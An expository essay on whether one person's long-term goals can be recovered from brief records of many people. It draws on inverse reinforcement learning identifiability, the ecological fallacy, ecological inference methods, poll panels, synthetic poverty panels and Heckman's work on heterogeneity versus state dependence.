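# Can one person's long-term goals be recovered from brief records of many people?

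## Why brief records of many people are used to infer one person's aims

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the agent wants it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and computer scientists have since applied IRL to robots, drivers and medical care.

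All of this work needs records of behaviour. The most plentiful records are short and come from many different people, while a person may need years to reach a goal. A long-term goal here means an outcome a person acts towards that lies beyond the period in which anyone observes them.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explained why long-term plans are hard to infer from the available data in a 2017 essay, later republished on the Alignment Forum. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because of a proposal, associated mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems could use it to learn human values. People often do things they dislike for the sake of something later, such as studying every night to do well in a test. To see such a plan unfold, an observer would want a coherent record of one person over a long time. But observers mostly have short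 snapshots of many people, because internet services routinely log their users and hardly anyone tracks a single person exhaustively for years, both online and offline.

### How the inference works

An observer who applies IRL starts with the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a driver, the states are the car's positions and headings, and the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. The observer also has a trace, the recorded sequence $(s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$ of the agent's states and actions, and lacks only the reward function $R$.

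The observer then tries out candidates. For each candidate $R$, the observer works out the policy that would serve it best (a policy gives the probability of each action in each state) and checks how probable the recorded actions are under that policy. In the Bayesian form that Steinhardt and Evans use,

$$P(R \mid \text{trace}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{i=0}^{n}\pi_R(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $P(R)$ is the observer's belief before seeing the trace and $\pi_R$ is the policy for $R$. Most applications allow for mistakes, so that better actions are likelier without being certain.

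Usually more than one candidate reward fits the recorded behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two simple reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any trace. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also does not change what a perfect optimiser does.

Pooling many people's records can work very well for some purposes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned rewards for road segments from users' de-identified trips, on a network of about 200 million states. It learned one reward function per region, shared by all travellers there. The share of suggested routes that exactly matched the route taken rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. Trips suit this approach because each one ends at its destination,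 so the record contains the aim and only the traveller's taste in roads is left to infer. Suggesting a good route for the typical traveller also doesn't require knowing how any one driver differs from the typical.

### Snapshots and panels

A cross-section is a data set in which each person is observed once, or for one short stretch, all at about the same date. A repeated cross-section is a series of cross-sections taken at different dates, with different people each time. In a panel, researchers observe the same people at several dates.

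The Current Population Survey in the United States and the Family Expenditure Survey in the United Kingdom are repeated cross-sections. *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections* (Verbeek, 2007) notes that such surveys are limited by their lack of individual histories. However, they tend to be larger than panels, cover longer periods, and suffer much less from people dropping out. The German Socio-Economic Panel, by contrast, has tried to re-interview the members of its households every year since 1984. IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* uses poverty to show why this is useful. A single measurement shows who is poor at the time, but finding out whether their poverty is lasting or temporary requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

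Steinhardt and Evans borrow these terms from econometrics, along with the lesson that individual-level effects are hard to infer from cross-sectional data. Their example is a campaign poll in which a small net gain may result from much larger movements in both directions. The same problem arises with goals, because two people doing different things on the same day may be at different stages of the same plan or may have different plans.

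### Two worlds with the same snapshot

Suppose half of a population is studying and half is working. Suppose also that everyone stays in the population for ten years and that equal numbers enter each year. In world A, everyone studies for five years and then works for five. In world B, half of the entrants study for all ten years, and the rest work for all ten.

A survey on any one day finds 50% studying in both worlds. So does a survey in each of the next hundred years, as long as the interviewers draw fresh people every time. If they go back to the same people after one year, they find this:

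| What a person did at the first and second look | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Studying, then studying | 40% | 45% |
| Studying, then working | 10% | 0% |
| Working, then working | 40% | 45% |
| Left the population in between | 10% | 10% |

A single student who has moved into work rules out world B. In world A, a fifth of the students make that move within the year, so the chance that none of twenty randomly chosen students makes it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Observing twenty students twice will therefore almost always distinguish the two worlds, which observing a million people once cannot do. The time between observations also matters, because after a single day only about one student in 1,800 would have moved.

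Now let an analyst feed the snapshot to an IRL program that treats everybody as one agent. The program has to explain someone who studies half the time. Under the common softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward,

$$\frac{e^{r_{\text{study}}}}{e^{r_{\text{study}}}+e^{r_{\text{work}}}}=\frac{1}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{study}}=r_{\text{work}}.$$

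In World A, people study to get a job, while in World B, some people are devoted to study and others to work. The composite agent, the single imaginary person whose goals best fit the pooled data, is indifferent between studying and working, unlike anyone in either world.

Recording each person's age would help distinguish the two worlds, since the students are all recent entrants in world A and of every age in world B. But it would not distinguish world A from a world in which the younger generation has taken up study for life. Steinhardt and Evans also expect demographic data to be useful but perhaps insufficient.

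### Four things one might want to know

Someone who says that pooled data "reveal what people want" could mean any of four things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

| Target | In the example | After one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The population average | The share of people studying | Known: 50% |
| The distribution of goals | One shared plan, or two types in equal numbers | Open |
| One person's goal | Whether this student wants a job later or wants to go on studying | Open |
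| One person's path over time | When, if ever, this student will start work | Open |

Knowing one of these does not necessarily give the next. If the analyst learns that world B is the true one, they know the full distribution of goals, but a stranger's two possible goals remain equally likely until the analyst sees what the stranger does. In world A, the distribution does reveal each person's goal, because everyone has the same one, but it does not fully determine their path. A student of unknown seniority, for example, may have five years of study left or a few weeks. The two worlds differ in heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in goals, tastes or circumstances. The less heterogeneity there is, the more an observer can infer about one person from a fact about the population.

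### Why more people do not help

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls a quantity identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the available type would uniquely determine it.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with separating this question from the problem of sampling error in 1949. Interviewing more people reduces sampling error. If a surveyor interviews 1,000 people once, the standard error of the share studying is about 1.6 percentage points, and with a million people it falls to 0.05 points. But more interviews don't help distinguish world A from world B, because each answer, "studying" or "working", has probability one half in both. Any particular set of $n$ answers therefore has probability $(1/2)^n$ in both worlds, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 whatever $n$ is. An observer who began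 with even odds on the two worlds still has even odds after interviewing everybody.

Manski sees only two ways to solve this problem, stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. The second look at the same people is a different kind of data. An analyst who instead assumes that no fixed types exist can infer world A from the snapshot, but that conclusion then comes entirely from the assumption. Verbeek shows that economists can use repeated cross-sections to estimate several models that seem to require a panel. They group people by fixed characteristics, such as year of birth, and follow the group averages. He warns that the conditions for this are typically strong and often hard to test.

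### If the whole policy were known

When the Alignment Forum republished the essay, Rohin Shah added that having only short-term data on each human would not be a problem if one had the entire human policy. A full policy covers situations the person has not yet reached. For a student in the example, it would include what the student does in year six, so an observer could tell the worlds apart without waiting. Nobody has a full policy for a real person. Still, Shah attributes the difficulty to missing observations of each individual, which is a practical shortage that could in principle be fixed.

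A complete policy would still leave part of the reward open, however. Cao and colleagues prove this for agents whose choices include some randomness, of strength $\lambda$, and who discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Given the policy $\pi$, one can choose any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, and the reward

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

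will produce exactly that policy. A count of unknowns makes the result plausible. With ten states and two actions in each, the reward has twenty numbers. The policy supplies ten, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to one, and ten remain free. The freedom lies between present and future reward. The same behaviour fits a student who enjoys studying and a student who dislikes it and prizes what it leads to, which is the very distinction that matters for long-term goals.

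Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant if they know the policies it produces under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into an easily checked condition on several observed agents. The result requires all the agents to share one reward function. People in a large population do differ in patience and circumstances, but an analyst who has only snapshots cannot know whether they share a reward function.

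How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups rewards that a given kind of data cannot distinguish. If every reward in the same group as the true one has the same best policy, any of them is enough for finding a good policy. Predicting what the student would do if the job became available without the degree is more demanding, because the two explanations lead to different predictions.

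### Long records with holes in them

Steinhardt and Evans note that some companies, such as Facebook and Google, hold long records of the same people, but argue that these data are systematically incomplete because they cover only what happens online. A student's log shows visits to course notes and Wikipedia, but is much less likely to show that the student took the final exam, passed it and got an internship. The log therefore records steps toward the goal but is likely to omit the goal itself. Adding more users doesn't solve this, because their logs are likely to omit the same kinds of events.

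Researchers have since built closer records of individuals, on a small scale. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. They describe such data as scarce because it is expensive to collect. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.57 million app events from 1,972 people in three longitudinal cohorts. They identified the right participant on the first guess in 15–22% of cases from activity traces alone. People's phone habits are evidently distinctive, but knowing a person's habits falls short of knowing their goals.

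*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to infer goals, a system called Tempo that ran on 14 people's laptops for a week. Tempo took screenshots and used a language model to work up from single actions to "strivings", statements of what a person is pursuing over the long run. Participants had also answered twelve questions about their lives beforehand. They rated 80% of the statements positively for accuracy when Tempo used those answers, and 79% when it did not. Leaving out the answers made a larger difference to whether the statements reflected a person's priorities rather than what they happened to do that week, with positive ratings falling from 87% to 73%. The sample is tiny, and some participants accepted flattering statements without checking the evidence. Still, the results fit the argument above that screen records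 are enough to describe behaviour, but identifying its purpose takes other information.

Sapkota and colleagues report the gap that Steinhardt and Evans had predicted. Participants described relationships, health and other offline parts of life as central to their goals, but little of this appeared in the screenshots, and the inferred strivings skewed towards work. One participant said the system would have to know about the years before the laptop.

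## Census tables and opinion polls

Worlds A and B had the same share of people studying, even though individual lives in the two worlds differed. Sociologists met this difficulty long before anyone logged behaviour online, because the available statistics described areas rather than people. In 1950, W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* reviewed many respected studies of voting, crime and birth rates, all of which correlated percentages for areas in order to learn about individuals. Robinson examined whether correlations between areas could substitute for correlations between individuals.

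### Robinson's correlations

The 1930 United States census allowed a direct test because it reported illiteracy by race, birthplace and area for about 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson computed each correlation in two ways. An individual correlation compares people by whether they are foreign-born and whether they are illiterate. An ecological correlation compares areas by the percentage of residents who are foreign-born and the percentage who are illiterate.

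| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Illiteracy was higher among immigrants (9.9%) than among natives (3.1%), but lower in areas with more immigrants. Anyone who used the area figures to draw conclusions about individuals would therefore have got the direction wrong. For race, the area figures gave the right direction (16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate), but the correlation across divisions was more than four times the correlation across individuals. In 2011 Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for birthplace. The corrected state correlation is still negative, at −0.46, so the reversal remains.

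The sign flips because immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. Suppose, in two invented states, that 10% of immigrants are illiterate. In the northern state, immigrants make up 20% of the population and 1% of natives are illiterate, so the overall illiteracy rate is 2.8%. In the southern state, immigrants make up 5% of the population and 8% of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is 8.1%. The northern state has four times the share of immigrants but about a third of the illiteracy rate, although immigrants are the less literate group in both states.

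Robinson's formula separates the two effects. Rearranged, it reads

$$r = r_E\,\eta_X\eta_Y + r_W\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_E$ is the ecological correlation, and $r_W$ is the average correlation among individuals within the same area. The two $\eta$ terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, where $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that lies between areas. Suppose that share were 4% for both birthplace and illiteracy, so that each $\eta$ is 0.2. The ecological correlation would then have a weight of 0.04 and the within-area correlation a weight of 0.96. With Robinson's ecological correlation of −0.619, a within-area correlation of about 0.15 would give the 0.118 that he found for individuals.

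The formula also explains why ecological correlations grow as the areas get bigger. Merging states into divisions averages away more of the variation between people, so both $\eta$ terms shrink. The within-area correlation also rises a little, which lowers the ecological correlation, but Robinson found that the shrinking $\eta$ terms have the larger effect. For the ecological and individual correlations to be equal, traits would have to be correlated at least as strongly within areas as in the whole country. Robinson thought all the evidence was against that, because people in the same area tend to be more alike. He concluded that ecological correlations cannot validly replace individual ones.

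Hanan Selvin named the mistake the ecological fallacy in 1958. It consists in drawing a conclusion about individuals from a relation that holds between groups. (Even a correct individual correlation describes differences between people, which is not yet a relation within one person over time.)

In 2009, Subramanian, Krieger and colleagues reanalyzed the 1930 data with a multilevel model that treated race and birthplace as properties of persons and school segregation laws as a property of states. States still differed in illiteracy after the model accounted for who lived there, and segregation laws were associated with higher illiteracy, most strongly among Black people. The team accepted Robinson's calculations, according to Harvard Medical School's account of the work, but objected that many scientists had come to distrust group-level data altogether. The state a person lived in was part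 of the explanation for that person's illiteracy, and individual records that omitted the state would have hidden this.

### What the totals fix

Robinson showed that the totals leave the individual relation open. Three years later Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out how far open. Suppose an area has $N$ people, $G$ of them in some group and $M$ of them illiterate, and let $a$ be the unknown number who are both. The other three cells of the table follow:

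| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | $a$ | $M-a$ | $M$ |
| Literate | $G-a$ | $N-G-M+a$ | $N-M$ |
| Total | $G$ | $N-G$ | $N$ |

No cell can hold a negative number of people, and this alone gives

$$\max(0,\;G+M-N)\;\le\; a\;\le\;\min(G,\,M).$$

Every whole number in that range is consistent with the totals. Dividing by $G$ turns the limits into bounds on the group's illiteracy rate.

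In New England in 1930 there were 6,702 thousand people aged ten and over, of whom 76 thousand were Black and 244 thousand were illiterate. The number who were both, $a$, lies between 0 and 76 thousand, so from these totals alone the illiteracy rate of Black New Englanders could be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate for white New Englanders must be between 2.5% and 3.7%, because between 168 and 244 thousand of the 6,626 thousand were illiterate. Robinson's full table shows that the true rates were 5.3% for Black New Englanders and 3.6% for white New Englanders. Given only the totals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate among individuals in New England could have been anywhere from −0.02 to 0.55, and it was actually 0.01.

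Totals therefore narrow the possible rates most for the majority, and may not narrow them for a small minority. Using smaller areas tightens the bounds somewhat, because one can bound each area separately and add up the results. Robinson printed the tables for four northern and western divisions. Merging them gives an upper bound of 83% on Black illiteracy, and bounding each division first lowers it to 74%, but the true figure was 4%. The method works much better where groups live apart, because in a precinct where everyone belongs to one group, the overall rate is that group's rate.

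### Goodman's regression and King's method

To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst has to add an assumption. Both of the best-known methods start from an identity that holds in every area $i$:

$$T_i = X_i\,b_i + (1-X_i)\,w_i.$$

For area $i$, $T_i$ is the overall rate, $X_i$ is the group's share of the population, and $b_i$ and $w_i$ are the unknown rates inside and outside the group. Each area therefore gives one equation with two unknowns.

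In 1953, Leo Goodman proposed treating $b$ and $w$ as the same everywhere, apart from variation unrelated to $X$. The areas then scatter around a straight line, and ordinary regression recovers both rates. If a party's vote share across counties follows $0.22 + 0.45\,C$, where $C$ is the share of Catholics, its estimated support is 22% among non-Catholics and 67% among Catholics.

The same procedure, applied to the two invented states above, gives an estimate of −25% for illiteracy among immigrants. Native illiteracy was lower in the state with more immigrants, which violates Goodman's assumption. The error is obvious here because the estimate is impossible, but with slightly different numbers it would have fallen between 0% and 100% and looked reasonable.

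A rival account, the neighborhood model, makes the opposite assumption, that behavior differs between areas but not between groups within an area. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* reports that researchers had concluded they could not tell the two accounts apart using area data, but argues that a more general form of Goodman's regression provides valid tests. Those tests still assume a linear model, so their results depend on whether that form is correct.

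The political scientist Gary King published another approach in 1997. In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, he accepts a description of it as a combination of the Duncan-Davis bounds with Goodman's regression. The totals of each area confine the pair $(b_i, w_i)$ to a line segment. King assumes that the pairs of all areas come from the same bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, and that they are unrelated to the group's share $X_i$. He estimates this distribution from all the segments, then uses it to find the most likely part of each segment. The method improves on Goodman's because no estimate can fall outside the bounds, but inside the bounds the result depends on an assumption much like Goodman's.

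The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues criticized the method on this point in 1998. They tested it on data for which they knew the true answer, and reported that its results could be badly wrong even when its diagnostics showed no problem. In a published reply, King defended it as a tool for analysts who also use the bounds, the diagnostics and their knowledge of the places studied, and who extend the basic model where it doesn't fit. Both sides accepted that the method relies partly on outside knowledge, but they disagreed about how often users would notice when they lacked it.

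The dispute matters in practice because American courts rely on these methods in Voting Rights Act cases to establish whether racial groups vote differently. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) notes that practitioners sometimes apply them without considering whether an ecological fallacy is possible, while other researchers refuse to draw any inference from aggregate data. It adds that researchers have rarely stated precisely when the fallacy occurs.

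A Voting Rights Act case needs only the average behaviour of a group, but a lawsuit over the 2004 election for governor of Washington depended on how particular people had voted. Some people had voted illegally, and the challengers wanted to subtract their votes. Because the ballot was secret, they assumed that each illegal voter had voted like the rest of the precinct. Christopher Adolph, an expert witness, compared this to working out the batting average of Ichiro Suzuki, the Seattle Mariners' star hitter, from the average of the whole team. The judge rejected the method as an ecological fallacy. The illegal voters were not a random sample of their precincts, and exact precinct totals, or even perfect averages for every group, could not correct for that.

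### Two polls as one table

The Duncan-Davis table works just as well with dates in place of attributes. Suppose a candidate has 48% support in one poll and 50% in a later poll of different people. The polls supply the margins, and the cells are what a panel would have shown:

| | Supports later | Does not support later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported earlier | $a$ | $48-a$ | 48% |
| Did not support earlier | $50-a$ | $2+a$ | 52% |
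| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The people who switched are in the top right and bottom left cells, $98-2a$ percent in all. Since $a$ can be anything from 0 to 48, between 2% and 98% of people may have switched. At one extreme, nobody left the candidate and 2% joined. At the other, every supporter left and almost everybody else joined.

Steinhardt and Evans use a milder example, a campaign poll in which Hillary Clinton gains two points after a speech. Either 2% of people moved from Trump to Clinton, or 6% did while 4% moved the other way. Voters' preferences are nearly settled in the first case but not in the second, and someone trying to work out what voters want would need to know which happened.

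### Who answered the polls in 2012

All of this assumes that both polls describe the same population. In the 2012 race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, they apparently did not. After the first debate, on October 3, Obama's lead in the polls vanished, and commentators wrote that voters were changing sides. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, examined who had answered the polls. Obama led 51–42 in Pew's September survey, and the candidates were tied at 46 in its October survey. But the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 had also dropped, from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for John McCain had risen from 32% to 37%. Because the two surveys were separate cross-sections, they could not show whether the debate had altered people's memories of 2008 or whether more Republicans and fewer Democrats were responding.

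So the researchers used a panel, offering daily surveys on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the campaign. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Their analysis covers the 83,283 who had answered at least once before the first debate, about four times each on average. The sample represented the electorate very poorly, since 93% were men and two thirds were under 30. But everyone had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote on first joining, before the debate could affect the answers.

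To correct the skew, the researchers sorted people into cells by sex, race, age, education and state, estimated support in each cell with a statistical model, and weighted the cells by their share of the 2008 electorate. Pollsters usually adjust for similar traits. The corrected Xbox data reproduced the famous swing, in which Obama's support fell six points in four days. When the researchers added party, ideology and past vote to the cells, the drop shrank to two or three points and Obama never lost the lead. Most of the swing had come from Democrats who stopped answering for a couple of weeks.

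A small net change could still hide large movements in both directions, as in the Clinton example. The panel data showed individual changes directly, because 12,425 people had answered in both the week before the debate and the week after. After adjustment, 3% had changed their answer. Only 0.5% had switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama. The largest group had moved from Obama to "other", which included the undecided.

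Taken at face value, Pew's figures of 51% and 46% imply that at least 5% of voters had started or stopped supporting Obama. The panel's estimate is below that minimum. The dates don't match exactly, but the discrepancy is probably due to errors in the margins themselves, and a bound calculated from inaccurate margins is unreliable.

The 3% estimate may not be reliable, because it rests on people who chose to answer twice within two weeks, and disappointment may well have led some supporters to skip the second survey. Gelman and colleagues mention that other panels show much larger offsetting movements between waves. Their result for the net swing is more reliable, because a second panel produced a similar result. The RAND Corporation paid 3,666 people to answer every week, and about 80% did. Obama's lowest share of the two-party vote was 51% in that panel and 50% in the Xbox survey, while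 in Pew's polls his share fell from 55% to 48%.

### Synthetic panels

Telling lasting poverty from temporary poverty normally takes a panel, but many countries have only repeated cross-sections. *Using Repeated Cross-Sections to Explore Movements Into and Out of Poverty* (Dang, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2014) narrows the range of possible answers with facts that do not change, such as the household head's year of birth, ethnicity and schooling.

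The procedure starts with a regression of log income on these characteristics, separately in each survey:

$$y_{i1}=\beta_1'x_i+\varepsilon_{i1},\qquad y_{i2}=\beta_2'x_i+\varepsilon_{i2}.$$

For a household interviewed only in the second survey, the first equation predicts what it would have earned at the time of the first. The residual $\varepsilon_{i1}$, which is how far the household was above or below the typical income for its background, is still unknown. The analyst fills it in under two extreme assumptions about $\rho$, the correlation between the residuals at the two dates. If $\rho$ is 1, a household that earned more than its background predicts in the second survey also did so in the first, and movement is at its minimum. The analyst then uses the household's own second-survey residual, rescaled. If $\rho$ is 0, a household's residual in the second survey is no guide to its residual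 in the first, and movement is at its maximum. The analyst then draws a residual at random from the first survey and averages over many draws. The true amount of movement should lie between these two estimates, provided that the two surveys sampled the same population and that $\rho$ is not negative.

Rongen, Lanjouw and Elbers (2026), in *A Bayesian-Inspired Approach to Improving the Precision of Synthetic Panel Estimates*, tested this on a real Tanzanian panel. They split it at random into two halves and treated each half as a separate cross-section. The overall poverty rate barely changed, from 35.9% in 2014 to 36.1% in 2020. They also tried deriving $\rho$ from 45 income and consumption correlations from real panels in 24 countries, leaving out Tanzania's own figure for those years, instead of letting it range from 0 to 1. This version also assumes that the residuals are jointly normal.

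| What the analyst uses | Estimated share of people who fell into poverty |
|---|---|
| The two poverty rates alone | 0–36% |
| Background characteristics, $\rho$ between 0 and 1 | 4–18% |
| Background characteristics, $\rho$ from panels elsewhere | 13–18% |
| The real panel | 13.8% |

The top row is the Duncan-Davis bound. Background characteristics cut its width by more than half, and the correlations from elsewhere accounted for most of the remaining narrowing. The range for the chance that a poor rural Tanzanian escaped poverty went from 9–45% to 33–46%, and the real panel gave 33%.

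With the better of two income models, the narrower ranges contained the true share in nine of twelve cases, while the wide bounds contained it in all twelve. All three misses were in towns, though most were by a small margin. Rongen and colleagues point out that the urban sample was small and that the model treats a household's location as fixed, although 17% of the panel households switched between urban and rural classification over the six years. For any single household, the method gives only a probability, which is the same for every household with the same background.

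Results from richer countries are less encouraging. Hérault and Jenkins (2019), in *How valid are synthetic panel estimates of poverty dynamics?*, used high-quality panels from Australia and Britain as the benchmark. The bounds almost always contained the true figure but could be wide. Hérault and Jenkins also tested point estimates, which take $\rho$ from the average incomes of birth cohorts in the two cross-sections and so need no panel from any country. These were distinctly less accurate than in earlier tests on poorer countries, and they varied with the ages included, the poverty line and the years chosen.

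Dang and Lanjouw (2022), in *Measuring Poverty Dynamics with Synthetic Panels Based on Repeated Cross-Sections*, attribute part of this to weak income models. The Australian and British regressions explained only 10–20% of the variation in income with more than thirty background variables, while their own mostly explained 20–50% with seven. This seems fair, because the less the background variables explain, the more the results depend on the residuals. But they treat the sensitivity to how cohorts are defined as a deeper concern. They also acknowledge that testing the assumption of joint normality requires panel data.

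## How one employment rate can arise from different working lives

In 1973 the economist Yoram Ben-Porath, commenting on Jacob Mincer's model of married women's labour supply, pointed out that an employment rate of 50% fits two opposite accounts. Half of the women may work every year while the other half never work, in which case the rate doesn't describe any individual woman's working life. Alternatively, every woman may work half the time, so that a survey finds each one in work with probability one half.

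When an employment rate rises, changes in workers' average experience can help distinguish between different working lives. The share of married American women in the labour force grew fivefold over about half a century. If every woman had worked for more of her life, working women would have become much more experienced on average. Goldin (1983), in *Life-Cycle Labor Force Participation of Married Women*, used the work histories of women born between the 1880s and the 1910s and found no substantial increase in average experience. Married women who had jobs tended to keep working, and the women who joined them had hardly worked before.

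### Between the two extremes

James Heckman and Robert Willis published a model in 1977 that covers both of Ben-Porath's accounts and everything in between. Each woman has her own yearly chance of working, $p$, which stays the same over time. Women with the same measured characteristics $x$, such as education and number of children, can still differ in $p$. The model assumes that their chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters $a=e^{\alpha x}$ and $b=e^{\beta x}$. The average chance is then

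$$\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)x}},$$

which is the ordinary logistic curve, hence the name "beta-logistic". A cross-section reveals only this average, so it identifies the difference $\alpha-\beta$ and neither parameter alone. Doubling both $a$ and $b$ leaves the average where it was but brings the women's chances closer together.

A simplified version with $a=b$ and no measured characteristics makes the arithmetic easy. The average chance is now 50% whatever $a$ is. A small $a$ pushes most women's chances towards 0 or 1, $a=1$ spreads them evenly, and a large $a$ gathers them around one half. Because the same $p$ applies in both years, the chance that a randomly chosen woman works two years running is

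$$\mathrm{E}[p^2]=\frac{a+1}{2(2a+1)}.$$

| $a$ | Work in any one year | Work two years running | Chance that a woman in work also works next year | Work ten years running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 46% | 92% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 26% | 52% | 0.5% |
| Very large | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.1% |

The top and bottom rows show Ben-Porath's two accounts. Telling the rows apart requires a second interview with the same women, as with worlds A and B.

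The Beta distribution is only a convenience here. De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, split the variance of any yes-or-no choice $D$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is variation within each person from year to year, and the second is lasting differences between people. A cross-section gives only the sum of the two. Two waves (rounds of interviews with the same people) give both parts if each person's $p$ is stable and her draws are independent, because the covariance between the two years then equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. Lasting differences account for 83% of the variance when $a=0.1$ and 5% when $a=10$. More waves reveal more of the shape of the distribution of $p$, but $T$ waves determine only its first $T$ moments (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^T$). Sorting people into unlabelled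 types can require even longer records.

Heckman and Willis fitted their model to the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics, which follows American families from year to year. They found a U-shaped distribution, in which most women worked nearly all the time or hardly ever. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, printed some of the underlying histories. Of 198 white women who were aged 45–59 in 1968 and stayed married to the same man, 51% worked in 1969 and 43% worked in both 1968 and 1969. That is close to the row for $a=0.1$. Over three years, 83% of them worked either every year or not at all. (A woman counted as working if she did any paid work during the year, so the figures miss shorter interruptions.)

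One of Heckman's models leaves these differences out, using only what a single cross-section could support and treating women with the same measured characteristics as identical. It predicted that 73 of the 198 women would work in all three years from 1971 to 1973 or in none of them. The actual number was 172. The model predicted that most of the women would move in and out of work, but very few did.

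### When working makes later work likelier

A fixed $p$ is an assumption. The women may have started out alike, and those who happened to find jobs may have become more likely to work later because they gained skills or contacts. Heckman calls this true state dependence, meaning that an otherwise identical woman who had not worked would behave differently afterwards. The dependence is spurious if past work predicts later work only because some women were always more likely to work.

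Heckman uses urns to explain the contrast. Each year a woman draws a ball from her urn, works if it is red, and puts it back. Under heterogeneity, the urns have different mixtures of red and black balls, and the mixtures never change. Under state dependence, all the urns start with the same mixture, but each red draw adds red balls to that woman's urn.

It matters to governments which explanation is right. If unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, as the economist Edmund Phelps argued, a temporary policy that keeps people in work can lower unemployment for years. If some people are just more prone to unemployment, the policy's effect ends when the policy does.

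Two waves of data can't show whether working one year affects a woman's chance of working the next. Suppose all women are identical, and anyone who works this year has an 11 in 12 chance of working next year, while anyone who doesn't has a 1 in 12 chance. Half of them work in any year, 46% work two years running, and 4% switch in each direction. The Beta model with $a=0.1$ gives the same figures, even though a woman's past work has no effect on her chance of working in that model.

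A third wave separates these two models. Write 1 for a year of work and 0 for a year without, so that 110 means two years of work followed by one without. If a woman's chance $p$ is fixed and her years are independent, then 110, 101 and 011 all have probability $p^2(1-p)$, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Averaging over women keeps the three patterns equally frequent, whatever the distribution of $p$. Under state dependence, 110 and 011 require one switch and 101 requires two. In the population of identical women,

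$$P(110)=P(011)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\approx 3.8\%,\qquad P(101)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\approx 0.3\%.$$

Here is what each model predicts for 198 women, rounded to whole numbers, next to Heckman's counts for the older women in 1968–70:

| Pattern | Fixed differences ($a=0.1$) | State dependence (identical women) | Heckman's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 87 | 83 | 78 |
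| 000 | 87 | 83 | 87 |
| 110 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 011 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 101 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 001 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 010 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The patterns with two years of work look like state dependence, and those with one year look like fixed differences. Only 33 of the women changed status, so chance could explain much of this. Among 332 women aged 30–44, the counts are more clearly unequal, with 24 cases of 110, 20 of 011 and only 5 of 101.

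Unequal counts can also arise without state dependence, as Heckman describes with another urn. Every year somebody replaces a random handful of balls in each woman's urn, whatever she drew. A parent's illness, for example, might keep a woman at home for two years and then stop mattering. Neighbouring years then resemble each other more than distant ones, so 101 becomes rare even though working has no effect on later work. De Paula and Tamer likewise note that unequal counts alone are not enough to distinguish state dependence from lingering shocks or from people whose types change.

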